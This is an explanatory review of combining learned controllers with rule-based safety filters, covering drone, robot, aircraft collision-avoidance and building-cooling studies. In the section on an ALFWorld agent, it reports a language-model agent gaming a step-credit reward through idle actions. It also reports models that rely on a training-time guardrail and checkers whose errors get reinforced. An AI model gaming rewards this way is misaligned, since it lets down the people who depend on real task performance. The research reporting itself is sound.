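In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the size of the penalty. Their simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight, with a predictive safety filter that kept it inside a set of limits. They trained some controllers with the filter on, starting those training flights only from states the filter could keep safe and subtracting α times the squared size of each correction from the reward. They trained others without the filter, some with a fixed penalty β for each step outside the limits. The maximum score is 250.

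| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199 | 207 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The controller with α = 1 scored best in normal use but hardly followed the path without its filter. Raising α to 10 lowered the normal-use score by about three points and prevented this failure, although results without the filter still varied widely between runs. A designer who tuned α with the filter always on would have chosen the controller that failed without it.

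Without the filter, a drone could get a high score on an unsafe flight. The permitted box was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so the drone had to leave the box to follow the whole path. All the controllers broke constraints when the filter was off, though larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

The filter improved training more than it improved the final score. When both flew with the filter on, the best controller trained with it scored only 2% more than the best one trained without it. But with the filter, the drone broke constraints on 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% or more without it, which matters if training takes place on a real machine. The controller also learned in fewer steps, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

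### Worse than a controller that never had a filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested the effects of the filter and the penalty separately. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, using a barrier-function filter, a penalty for proposing actions that the filter would correct, both, or neither. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

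| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the controller trained with only the filter did worse than the controller trained with neither. This matters for the claim that a hybrid is more robust than its parts, because if the filter fails or a fault disconnects it, the remaining learned controller is weaker than one produced by ordinary training.

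With the filter off, the controller trained with both methods beat the one trained with only the penalty by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 layouts. When the experimenters added random disturbances to the motion during training, the gap grew to about four points. They did not test the penalty-only controller with the filter on. It might also have reached 99%, in which case filtering during training would have added nothing to the final hybrid.

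Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it without the filter. It avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, while a robot trained with neither method stumbled on the stairs. They did not try either method alone on the robot. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports worse control on three simulated tasks after disabling the filter and the penalty together, so its result also can't show which of them mattered.

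### Why any penalty should work, and why small ones don't

In theory, a penalty on interventions does not change the best behaviour available to a filtered controller. If any policy instead proposed the actions that the filter would have executed, the machine would move exactly as before, but the policy would never trigger the filter and would incur no penalty. The policy with the highest total reward therefore proposes only permitted actions, and it would behave the same way without the filter. This holds for any penalty above zero.

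The argument assumes that training finds the best policy, but in practice it only comes close. With α = 0.1, the drone's controller could gain so little by avoiding corrections that other errors in training probably hid the difference. A large penalty can lower the score because PPO explores by varying its actions at random, so a policy that works close to a limit will often cross it by accident. If each crossing brings a large penalty, the policy earns more reward in training by staying further from the limit, which may be why the drone's score fell to 202 at α = 100.

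Markgraf and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested penalties on four simulated tasks with advantage actor-critic, another method that explores at random. The penalty clearly improved the scores for balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, where the safest states are also the best ones. It slightly improved the score for energy management and slightly worsened the score for a navigation task in which the shortest path runs close to obstacles.

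A designer can also set a limit on corrections and let the training program find the penalty. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, does this for heating control in simulated buildings. A barrier-function filter can change the proposed action, and so can a guard that keeps commands close to those in past safe records. The training program raises the penalty while the average correction is above the limit and lowers it when the average falls below the limit. Wang measures the safety of both the proposed action and the executed one, using a model to predict how far the temperature would leave the comfort range after each.

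| Controller | Average correction | Predicted violation, proposed action | Predicted violation, executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, no budget | 0.590 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Large network, budget | 0.229 | 0.028 | 0.159 |
| Small network, no budget | 0.469 | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| Small network, budget | 0.259 | 0.053 | 0.363 |
| Quantum circuit, no budget | 0.329 | 0.048 | 0.316 |
| Quantum circuit, budget | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.305 |

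Wang emphasises the quantum circuit, a small experimental model whose corrections and violations both fell slightly. Among the ordinary networks, the large one needed 61% less correction with the budget, but its executed violations tripled, so relying less on a filter does not necessarily mean being safer. The budget may not be the only cause, because the versions with a budget also trained to save energy, while the others only imitated past safe actions.

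Wang is concerned that filters hide unsafe policies by repairing their actions. In this table, the executed action has a larger predicted violation than the proposed one for every learned controller, so the protective layers made the temperature worse on average. For the networks without a budget, the guard made most of the corrections. It prevented odd combinations of commands, which is its purpose, but it is not designed to prevent discomfort. The large network had trained partly on a learned estimate of energy use, and with the guard off it found commands that the estimate wrongly rated as low-energy. The simulated building then used 2.6 million kilowatt-hours, compared with 586 with the guard on.

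### Relying on the filter by design

Reliance on the filter matters less if the filter is always on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the controller's eventual performance. In the earlier filter bound, d is zero if the filter never rules out the best action. In the paper's experiments, controllers trained under a filter earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

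*FAITH* (2026), like *Turning Safety into Competence*, trains the controller to work with its filter, and it adds no safety term to the reward. It keeps records of earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe steps so that its learned filter stays accurate. Without these records, the filter would have fewer examples of the danger it has to recognise as the controller improved.

A controller that has adapted to one filter may perform badly with another. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield is updated during training as the model of the system improves. In three of the test environments, reward dropped after an update and recovered only once the policy had adapted. An engineer who corrects a filter in a finished product could cause the same drop, and there would be no further training to reverse it. A test run before the correction would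 not detect this, so it makes sense to repeat the test with the filter on after every change to the rules.

### Rules that add to the reward

A rule can also act on the reward alone. As mentioned earlier, one form of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999. With Φ(s) as the score of state s, called its potential, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

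F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run that starts in s₀, the discounted extra rewards are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the actions. The same argument applies from any state, so:

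new Q\*(s, a) = old Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The Q-values of all the actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If the car's state has a potential of −1, the Q-values of holding speed and braking change from −2.97 and −1.19 to −1.97 and −0.19, and braking is still better by 1.78. If a run can end, the potential of the final state has to be zero, because no later step cancels it. Otherwise the controller could gain reward by ending the run in a high-potential state.

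An ordinary bonus, by contrast, can change which policy is best. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1, γ is 0.95, and a rule adds 0.1 for every step on which the controller does something. A controller that never finishes can collect a discounted total of 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, so stalling becomes the best policy. Potentials remove this incentive. If a controller moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back, it gains 0.95 on the first step and loses 1 on the second. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.95 and the round trip earns nothing.

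Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward that depends on the step but does not have this form changes the best policy in at least one system. Sometimes a rule is meant to change the best policy, as with the earlier penalty for following too closely. But a rule meant only as a hint about how to reach the goal is safer as a potential, because a poor hint can then slow learning, or result in a worse policy if training stops early, but can't change which policy is best.

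### An agent that learned to look around

In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (November 2026), Fan, Zheng and colleagues describe a rule that agents exploited. They trained a small language model to do household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Under the basic training method, GRPO, the model attempts each task several times. GRPO compares the final results and gives every step of an attempt the same credit. In the first round, 9 of the 16 tasks had no successful attempts, so the results gave no guidance on how to complete them.

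To give the agent more guidance, the researchers scored each step and reinforced steps with above-average scores. In one version, a hand-written rule gave 0 to a step that was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to any other step. In the other, a general-purpose model estimated the probability that the step had made progress. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after 60 rounds.

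| Credit for single steps | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Hand-written rule | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Learned score | 72.1 | 82.9 |

Training with the rule left the agent little better than before training, when it completed 7.6% of tasks in the seen rooms and 4.8% in new ones. The rule eliminated steps with no effect, as intended, even faster than the learned score did. But the agent increasingly looked around, checked what it was carrying and examined objects. The rule rewarded these actions because they have an effect, although they didn't help complete the task. The agent's success rate rose at first, then fell below that of the agent with no step credit. With the learned score, such idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

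Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The benefit of the learned score is better established. In a longer experiment with three runs per method, the score raised the success rate in seen rooms from 66% to 90%.

The comparison is also not clearly one between rules and learning, because the scoring model's prompt included written guidance. For example, it said that returning to a searched place without a reason, or an object the task does not need, should not count as progress. The scoring model was also given the outcome of the whole attempt. The hand-written rule used neither kind of information. A rule that checked whether an object was relevant might have done much better.

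Learned scores can also mislead an agent. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product. The scoring model therefore gave purchases low scores and searches high ones, and the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that sorted steps into kinds, such as searching or buying, and compared each step only with others of its kind. With this correction, the learned score raised success from 59% to 72%. No experiment tested the household rule and the learned score together.

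Fan and colleagues point out that their credit is not potential-based and can change which policy is best. It rewards each step without regard to what follows, so nothing cancels the gain from a useless action.

### Rule-based rewards for language models

Developers of language models combine learned and hand-written rewards in a similar way. A reward model, fitted to people's preferences between answers, scores each answer during training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) added scores for following written rules, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental. Another language model checked whether each answer followed the rules. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. Developers can also rewrite a rule more quickly than they can collect new human judgements.

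When answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, rules and learned checkers tend to make opposite errors. A rule that compares text exactly may reject "0.5" when the expected answer is "1/2". A learned checker can recognise that they are equal, but may also accept a wrong answer that looks convincing. Suppose the rule rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, while the learned checker rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If their errors are unrelated, the options are:

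| Accept an answer if | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The rule accepts it | 10% | 0% |
| The learned checker accepts it | 2% | 5% |
| Either accepts it | 0.2% | 5% |
| Both accept it | 11.8% | 0% |

In this invented example, accepting an answer when either checker accepts it gives the fewest errors if right and wrong answers are equally common, but it can still be the worse choice for training. Training reinforces whatever the checkers accept, so the model will produce more of the kind of wrong answers that pass, and the 5% will grow. Rejecting correct answers wastes training examples but doesn't reinforce mistakes.

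Language models can also come to rely on a safeguard that is present during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) trained models with a safety guardrail in their context and then tested them without it. Of the three training runs, the GRPO run had the highest average reward during training (0.855, compared with 0.793 and 0.784), but it showed no improvement on new prompts without the guardrail. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this, since the GRPO run used 1,000 training prompts and the others only 30. As with the drone, scores measured with the safeguard ranked the options incorrectly for use without it.

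## Statistical testing of whether the two parts fail together

Switching a filter off shows how well the learned part performs alone. The hybrid's safety also depends on how often the rules and the learned part fail in the same encounters.

Suppose the learned part of a driving controller fails in 1% of encounters with other cars, and the rules would also fail in 1%. If the failures were independent, both parts would fail in 1% of 1%, or 0.01% of encounters. But if the rules also fail in 20% of the cases in which the learned part fails, both fail in 0.2% of encounters, twenty times as often.

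### Why failure rates don't multiply

The two parts can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if they share no components. Suppose that 95% of encounters are easy, and neither part ever fails in them. The other 5% are hard, for example because another car cuts in on a wet road, and each part fails in 20% of those. Each part then fails in 1% of all encounters. If their failures are independent within the hard encounters, both parts fail in 4% of them, which is 0.2% of all encounters. A failure of the learned part is a sign that the encounter is hard, so the rules are more likely to fail too.

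Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

joint failure rate = (failure rate of A) × (failure rate of B) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the chances that parts A and B fail in a given kind of encounter. Their covariance is positive if both parts tend to fail in the same kinds of encounter. In the example it is 0.0019, while the product of the two failure rates is only 0.0001. The covariance can also be negative. For example, if the rules failed only in encounters that the learned part handles well, the two would never fail together. Designers rarely know the covariance, so they can't work out how safe the hybrid is from the two failure rates alone.

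### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

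The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of them eight versions failed at once.

The overlap varied greatly between pairs. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. Another pair shared 15 failures, close to the 11 expected under independence. No single correction factor would fit both pairs, so designers have to test the two parts they plan to combine.

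Some of the shared failures happened because programmers misunderstood the same thing. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees.

Voting still helped. Groups of three versions had an average failure rate of 0.004%, about 17 times lower than a single version's. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

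Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked without a proper development method and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

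*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail together, because different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also argued that its 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs could hardly differ. By then, a NASA-led team had already collected the same kind of data from 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, this team also rejected independence and included one of their critics.

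The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence, but it is less clear how much N-version programming improves reliability. In 2005 Lyu, who had been one of Knight and Leveson's critics, and his co-authors Cai and Vouk still described reliability and fault correlation as debatable topics in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

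A learned value function and a braking rule differ from each other more than two programs written to the same specification do, so their failures may overlap less. But the same people often write the rules, the reward and the simulator. If they forget that roads can be wet, neither part will account for it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. Coding agents could make shared mistakes more common, because a model that writes both the simulator and the rules may build the same misunderstanding into both.

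### A bound for rules that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether the simple part can fail at all, rather than how often. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, which no one could plausibly call fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

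They call a part "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in use. The argument has three steps:

- Both parts can fail together only if the complex part fails and the simple part is imperfect.
- In the worst case, an imperfect simple part fails every time the complex part does.
- Imperfection is a fixed property of the design, so it is the same in easy and hard encounters. If the complex part's failure rate is known, learning that the simple part is imperfect does not make a failure of the complex part in the next encounter any more likely.

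The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

joint failure rate ≤ (failure rate of the complex part) × (probability that the simple part is imperfect)

If the learned part fails in 1% of encounters and there is a 1% chance that the rules contain any dangerous fault, the bound is 0.01%. This equals the figure from the earlier naive calculation, but it requires much better rules. Rules that fail in 1% of encounters certainly contain a dangerous fault, so the bound for them is 1%, the same as for the learned part alone.

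The 0.01% is also an average over the designer's uncertainty. There is a 99% chance that the rules never miss a failure, and a 1% chance that the hybrid fails in up to 1% of encounters.

The bound is lower when the rules are few and simple, because each extra rule could be faulty. If each of 20 rules independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is 18%. The bound then rises from 0.01% to 0.18%.

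Justifying a small probability of imperfection takes a lot of work. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that captures the safety requirement, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. They consider probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible with such evidence. A fault found in the final assessment disproves the claim, and the designer then has to replace the simple part entirely. A proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. The braking rule based on dry-road braking was correct for its model but allowed a crash on a damp road.

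Designers are usually unsure of both numbers in the bound. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later showed that designers can multiply the two claimed limits and add their doubts about each. For example, someone who is 95% confident that the complex part's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the simple part's probability of imperfection is also below 1 in 10,000, can be 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to simple parts that are only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

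### Common causes and needless interventions

The product leaves out common-cause failures, such as a sensor error that affects both parts. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a failure:

joint failure rate ≤ C + (1 − C) × (failure rate of the complex part) × (probability that the simple part is imperfect)

With their example values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for the complex part and 1 in 100 for the simple part, the result is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common causes. Improving the complex and simple parts to 1 in 10,000 each would make their product negligible, but the total would still be just above 1 in 100,000. At that point, adding a second, different sensor helps more than improving the rules.

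A rule can create a common cause of failure, as it did in a 2005 fuel emergency. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft used whichever of its two fuel-control computers was rated healthier, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. The warning system suppressed the alarm from a separate fuel-level monitor unless both computers had failed. The mistaken rating of one computer as healthy therefore disabled both the pumping and the alarm.

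Rules can also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have revealed the problem.

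Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of needless interventions separately, by multiplying their rate by the harm each one causes. Designers can tolerate many more needless interventions if each one only prompts a pilot to check a gauge than if it blanks the displays.

### Measuring how many failures the rules catch

If the rules cannot be assumed perfect, the designer has to measure how often they fail in the same encounters as the learned part. One way is to run the learned part alone in random simulated encounters, save those in which it fails, and repeat them with the rules switched on. The rules' coverage is the share of these failures that they prevent.

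If the true coverage were 99%, the chance of preventing n failures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A designer therefore needs about 300 failures, all prevented, to claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence, or 473 failures if one is missed. If the learned part fails in 1% of encounters, observing 300 failures takes about 30,000 random encounters. A better learned part makes the test longer, so one that fails only once in 10,000 encounters requires about three million.

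Testing the hybrid directly takes as many runs as measuring the rules' coverage separately, but it doesn't show how much the rules contribute. If the hybrid completes 30,000 random encounters without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.01% is also what results if the learned value function fails in 1% of encounters and the rules catch 99% of those failures.

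Coverage also leaves out failures that the rules cause. The designer should repeat the other 29,700 encounters with the rules on. If 30 of them end in a crash, the rules cause crashes in 0.1% of encounters, ten times the limit on the failures they miss. Needless interventions also count against the rules, even when they do no damage. A rule that keeps the car parked would prevent every collision caused by the learned part's driving, so high coverage alone does not make a rule useful.

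The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and as varied as in real use. Three hundred slight variations of one cut-in provide little more evidence than a single failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing practical for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, provided the tests match real conditions and the tester can reliably recognise a failure.

Testers can't safely collect hundreds of failures from real vehicles. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that flight tests during development cover only a few scripted encounters, in which the aircraft always keep a safe distance. The failures have to come from simulation, so any error in the simulator affects the measured coverage.

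### Disagreements, shared faults and missing parts

Cases where the rules and the learned part would choose different actions help explain the test results. The tester can simulate both actions and sort the cases by whether the rule prevented a failure, caused one or made no difference. Each group calls for a different repair. For example, if most needless braking happens when a car in the next lane slows down, the rule probably needs better lane information.

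A log of disagreements omits cases in which both parts choose the same wrong action. Knight and Leveson raised this problem about a common method of testing pairs of programs, which treats an output as correct whenever the two programs agree. The tester needs a separate criterion for failure, such as whether the cars collided.

Random encounters may contain few shared faults, so the tester has to add them. In the car-following example, the tester could freeze the radar reading, add ten metres to the measured gap, or make the simulated road wetter than either part assumes. The resulting failure rate applies only when the fault is present. If both parts fail in 40% of encounters with a frozen radar, and the radar freezes in one encounter in 100,000, this fault adds 0.0004 percentage points to the joint failure rate. The tester may be able to measure the 40% precisely but have only a rough estimate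 of how often radars freeze.

The three-way comparison already removes the rules and the learned part in turn. The tester can also remove individual rules. If removing a rule doesn't change the results, the rule may be redundant, or the tests may never have included the situation it was written for. Deleting the rule reduces the chance of a fault if it is redundant, but could remove the only protection against a rare danger if it was never tested.

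Zheng and colleagues propose using test results to set the thresholds at which a monitor intervenes. The designer then needs new encounters to measure coverage, because a threshold chosen to catch 300 known failures will catch most of them.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing mostly produces encounters in which nothing happens, so adaptive stress testing trains a second program to make the controller fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

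The search program controls the random events in the simulation, such as turns and climbs by the pilots. It receives a large reward if the flight ends in a near-collision. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft, which guides it towards failures because the penalty shrinks as the aircraft get closer. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favours more likely failures. For example, two events with a probability of 0.1 each score −4.6 in total, while one event with a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9.

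The search works without access to the controller's internals. It sets the seeds for the simulator's random number generator and can return to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. This was essential because Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program.

A search of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations for each, found near-collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued an instruction but before the pilot responded, so following the instruction brought them closer together. Ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

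With three aircraft, the search found a problem in a hand-written rule. ACAS X aircraft coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and none manoeuvred. The developers already knew of the problem. The point-by-point check of the score table could not have found it, because it covered only two aircraft and left out coordination.

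Differential adaptive stress testing runs two controllers in separate simulators with the same random seeds and rewards the search when the first controller fails and the second doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X, which relies on computed scores, with the rule-based TCAS. For each system, they searched 2,700 starting situations for flights where it failed and the other didn't, and kept the ten best.

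| Near-collision with | But not with | Flights found | Starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

In one of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS prevented the near-collision by warning both pilots earlier. ACAS X tends to warn later, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft climb or descend fast. In one failure of TCAS, it reversed its instructions, and because the pilots responded after a delay, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times.

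Designers could use the same method to compare a hybrid with its learned part alone. A search for encounters in which only the hybrid crashes would find failures caused by the rules. To find joint failures, they could search for encounters in which both crash.

### Why a search can't measure a failure rate

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters, but 18% is not ACAS X's failure rate. In almost six million random encounters based on the same traffic model, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower. The prototypes differed, but the search's rate was higher mainly because it had 2,000 attempts at each encounter and only one had to produce a near-collision. The 39 and 28 flights in the table don't measure relative risk either.

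A search for failures can bias measured coverage in either direction. Suppose 90% of the learned part's failures involve cars cutting in, and the rules prevent all of them. The other 10% happen on ice, and the rules prevent half of those. The true coverage is 95%, but the measured coverage is 75% if half of the failures found by the search are on ice, and 100% if all of them are cut-ins. Three hundred failures from a search therefore can't replace 300 from random encounters in the sample-size calculation.

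Importance sampling can correct this bias if the tester knows how much more often the search produces each event. For example, if hard braking occurs in 0.1% of real encounters but 50% of simulated ones, each simulated case of hard braking counts as 0.002 of a case. Lee and colleagues' method instead looks for the most likely failure, so it doesn't provide these weights and is better suited to finding faults to repair.

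### Retraining on what the monitor finds

Designers can also use a monitor's findings to improve the learned part. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) did this for a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. The drone's controller was a neural network trained together with a second network that served as a barrier function.

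The monitor checked 1,000 simulated flights and flagged states where the drone was unsafe or where the barrier function violated a condition required to prove safety. The researchers then retrained both networks on the flagged states.

| Controller | Share of time in safe states |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.99% |
| Retrained on unsafe states only | 96.61% |
| Retrained on unsafe states and broken conditions | 99.13% |

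In a two-minute flight, the full method reduced the time in unsafe states from about seven seconds to one. It did better than the simple monitor although it flagged fewer states (548 compared with 878), probably because broken conditions can reveal a dangerous course before the drone becomes unsafe. But the repaired barrier function still broke one of its conditions about 9% of the time, so it does not prove that the drone is safe. Yu and colleagues also warn that retraining could in principle make a controller worse, although they never saw this happen.

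Retraining the learned part also changes the share of its failures that the rules catch. In the first example, the learned part failed in 1% of encounters and the rules missed 20% of those failures, so the hybrid failed in 0.2% of encounters. Suppose the designer retrains the learned part on every failure that the rules caught, and this removes all of those failures without adding new ones. The learned part now fails in only 0.2% of encounters, a fifth as often as before, but the rules miss all of the remaining failures. The coverage of the rules has dropped from 80% to zero, and the hybrid still fails in 0.2% of encounters.

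To make the hybrid safer, the designer also has to retrain on failures that the monitor missed, which means finding them by their outcomes, such as collisions. Retraining makes any earlier measurement of coverage out of date, and the 300 failures needed for a new one will take longer to collect because the learned part now fails less often.

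## Deployed systems and accident reports

Records of deployed systems cover conditions that simulators often leave out, such as drifting sensors and inattentive operators. But they seldom include the learned part running without its rules, because few operators would accept the risk. They therefore rarely allow a full comparison of the learned part alone, the rules alone, and the two together.

### Cooling two buildings with learned values

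Many large buildings use chilled water to remove heat from their rooms, and a chiller plant then cools the water again. The plant's chillers, pumps and cooling towers usually follow hand-written rules called a Sequence of Operations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a hybrid alternative, BCOOLER, at two sites. DeepMind and Google built BCOOLER with Trane, a building controls supplier.

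Every five minutes, BCOOLER takes 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes for any combination of settings. This prediction is a Q-value with a short horizon and no discounting, where lower values are better. The networks learn from the power use recorded after each action, not from their own estimates, so they avoid the errors that bootstrapping can spread. They also predict 24 other quantities that must stay within limits, such as the highest water temperature.

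BCOOLER then chooses its settings in four steps:

- A hand-written rule sets the number of chillers. A chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the networks look only 15 minutes ahead.
- The program generates up to 100,000 combinations of the other settings, all of which satisfy hand-set limits. There are 59 of these limits.
- It rejects any combination for which a predicted quantity would break its limit, after adding a safety margin equal to the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions.
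- It picks the combination with the lowest predicted power use, again after adding one standard deviation. On 5% of steps it instead makes a random choice that favours low predictions and high disagreement, to collect useful data.

For example, suppose the water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C) and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. The combination passes if the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.5°F but fails if it is 1°F. The margin in the last step counteracts maximisation bias. A combination with a predicted power use of 500 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 40 scores 540, so it ranks below one with a prediction of 510 and a standard deviation of 10, which scores 520.

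The margins help only when the networks' predictions differ. All ten networks have the same design and training data, so they can all make the same error, and the filter then approves a harmful action with high confidence. Only the limits on the settings themselves are certain to hold.

The Sequence of Operations was the fallback controller. It took over if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted combination. Staff could also switch BCOOLER off, and Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

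### Savings of 9% and 13%

The experimenters alternated daily between BCOOLER and the Sequence of Operations for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the Sequence of Operations at a university and 13% less at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It stayed within its limits about as often.

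This is a fairly strong comparison, because engineers had tuned the hand-written rules before the test. Part of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder, which reduced the chillers' power use by more than it increased the towers'. The savings grew over time, but more training data is only one possible reason. The team also fixed software faults during the test, and the cooler autumn weather left more room for improvement.

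The test measures what learning adds to a rule-based plant. Luo and colleagues did not test versions with individual parts removed, because each version would have needed a long run in varied weather. The test therefore does not show how the hand-written rules affected the savings, such as whether the savings would have been larger or smaller without the chiller rule.

The logs show that some limits were too strict. Sometimes the limits conflicted, so no combination of settings satisfied all of them. In other cases, BCOOLER would have chosen the same settings as the Sequence of Operations if its limits had allowed them. The engineers relaxed those limits, which reduces d, the loss from filtering in the earlier bound. The building managers had never had to write their requirements as exact inequalities before, and the old controller sometimes violated those requirements too.

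### Records that taught the networks to ignore actions

The existing records covered less than a year of operation under the Sequence of Operations, which had kept many settings constant. Networks trained on these records could predict power use well from the weather and demand alone. Their predictions often hardly changed when the settings did, so the networks were useless for choosing settings.

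A test of average prediction error did not reveal this problem, so the engineers wrote tests that changed one setting and checked whether the prediction changed by the amount they expected from the plant's known behaviour. For instance, two chillers use more power than one at a low cooling demand of about 700 kilowatts, but less at 2,800 kilowatts. The engineers relied mainly on these tests to choose which networks to deploy, and accepted a larger average error in return for better responses to the settings. They also trained only on data BCOOLER had collected, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

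Hand-written knowledge therefore improved the learned part before deployment and limited its actions afterwards. Learning also corrected an error that a simple rule would have missed. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. This correction would become a mistake if a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, at least until the networks learned from new data.

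### Google's data centres

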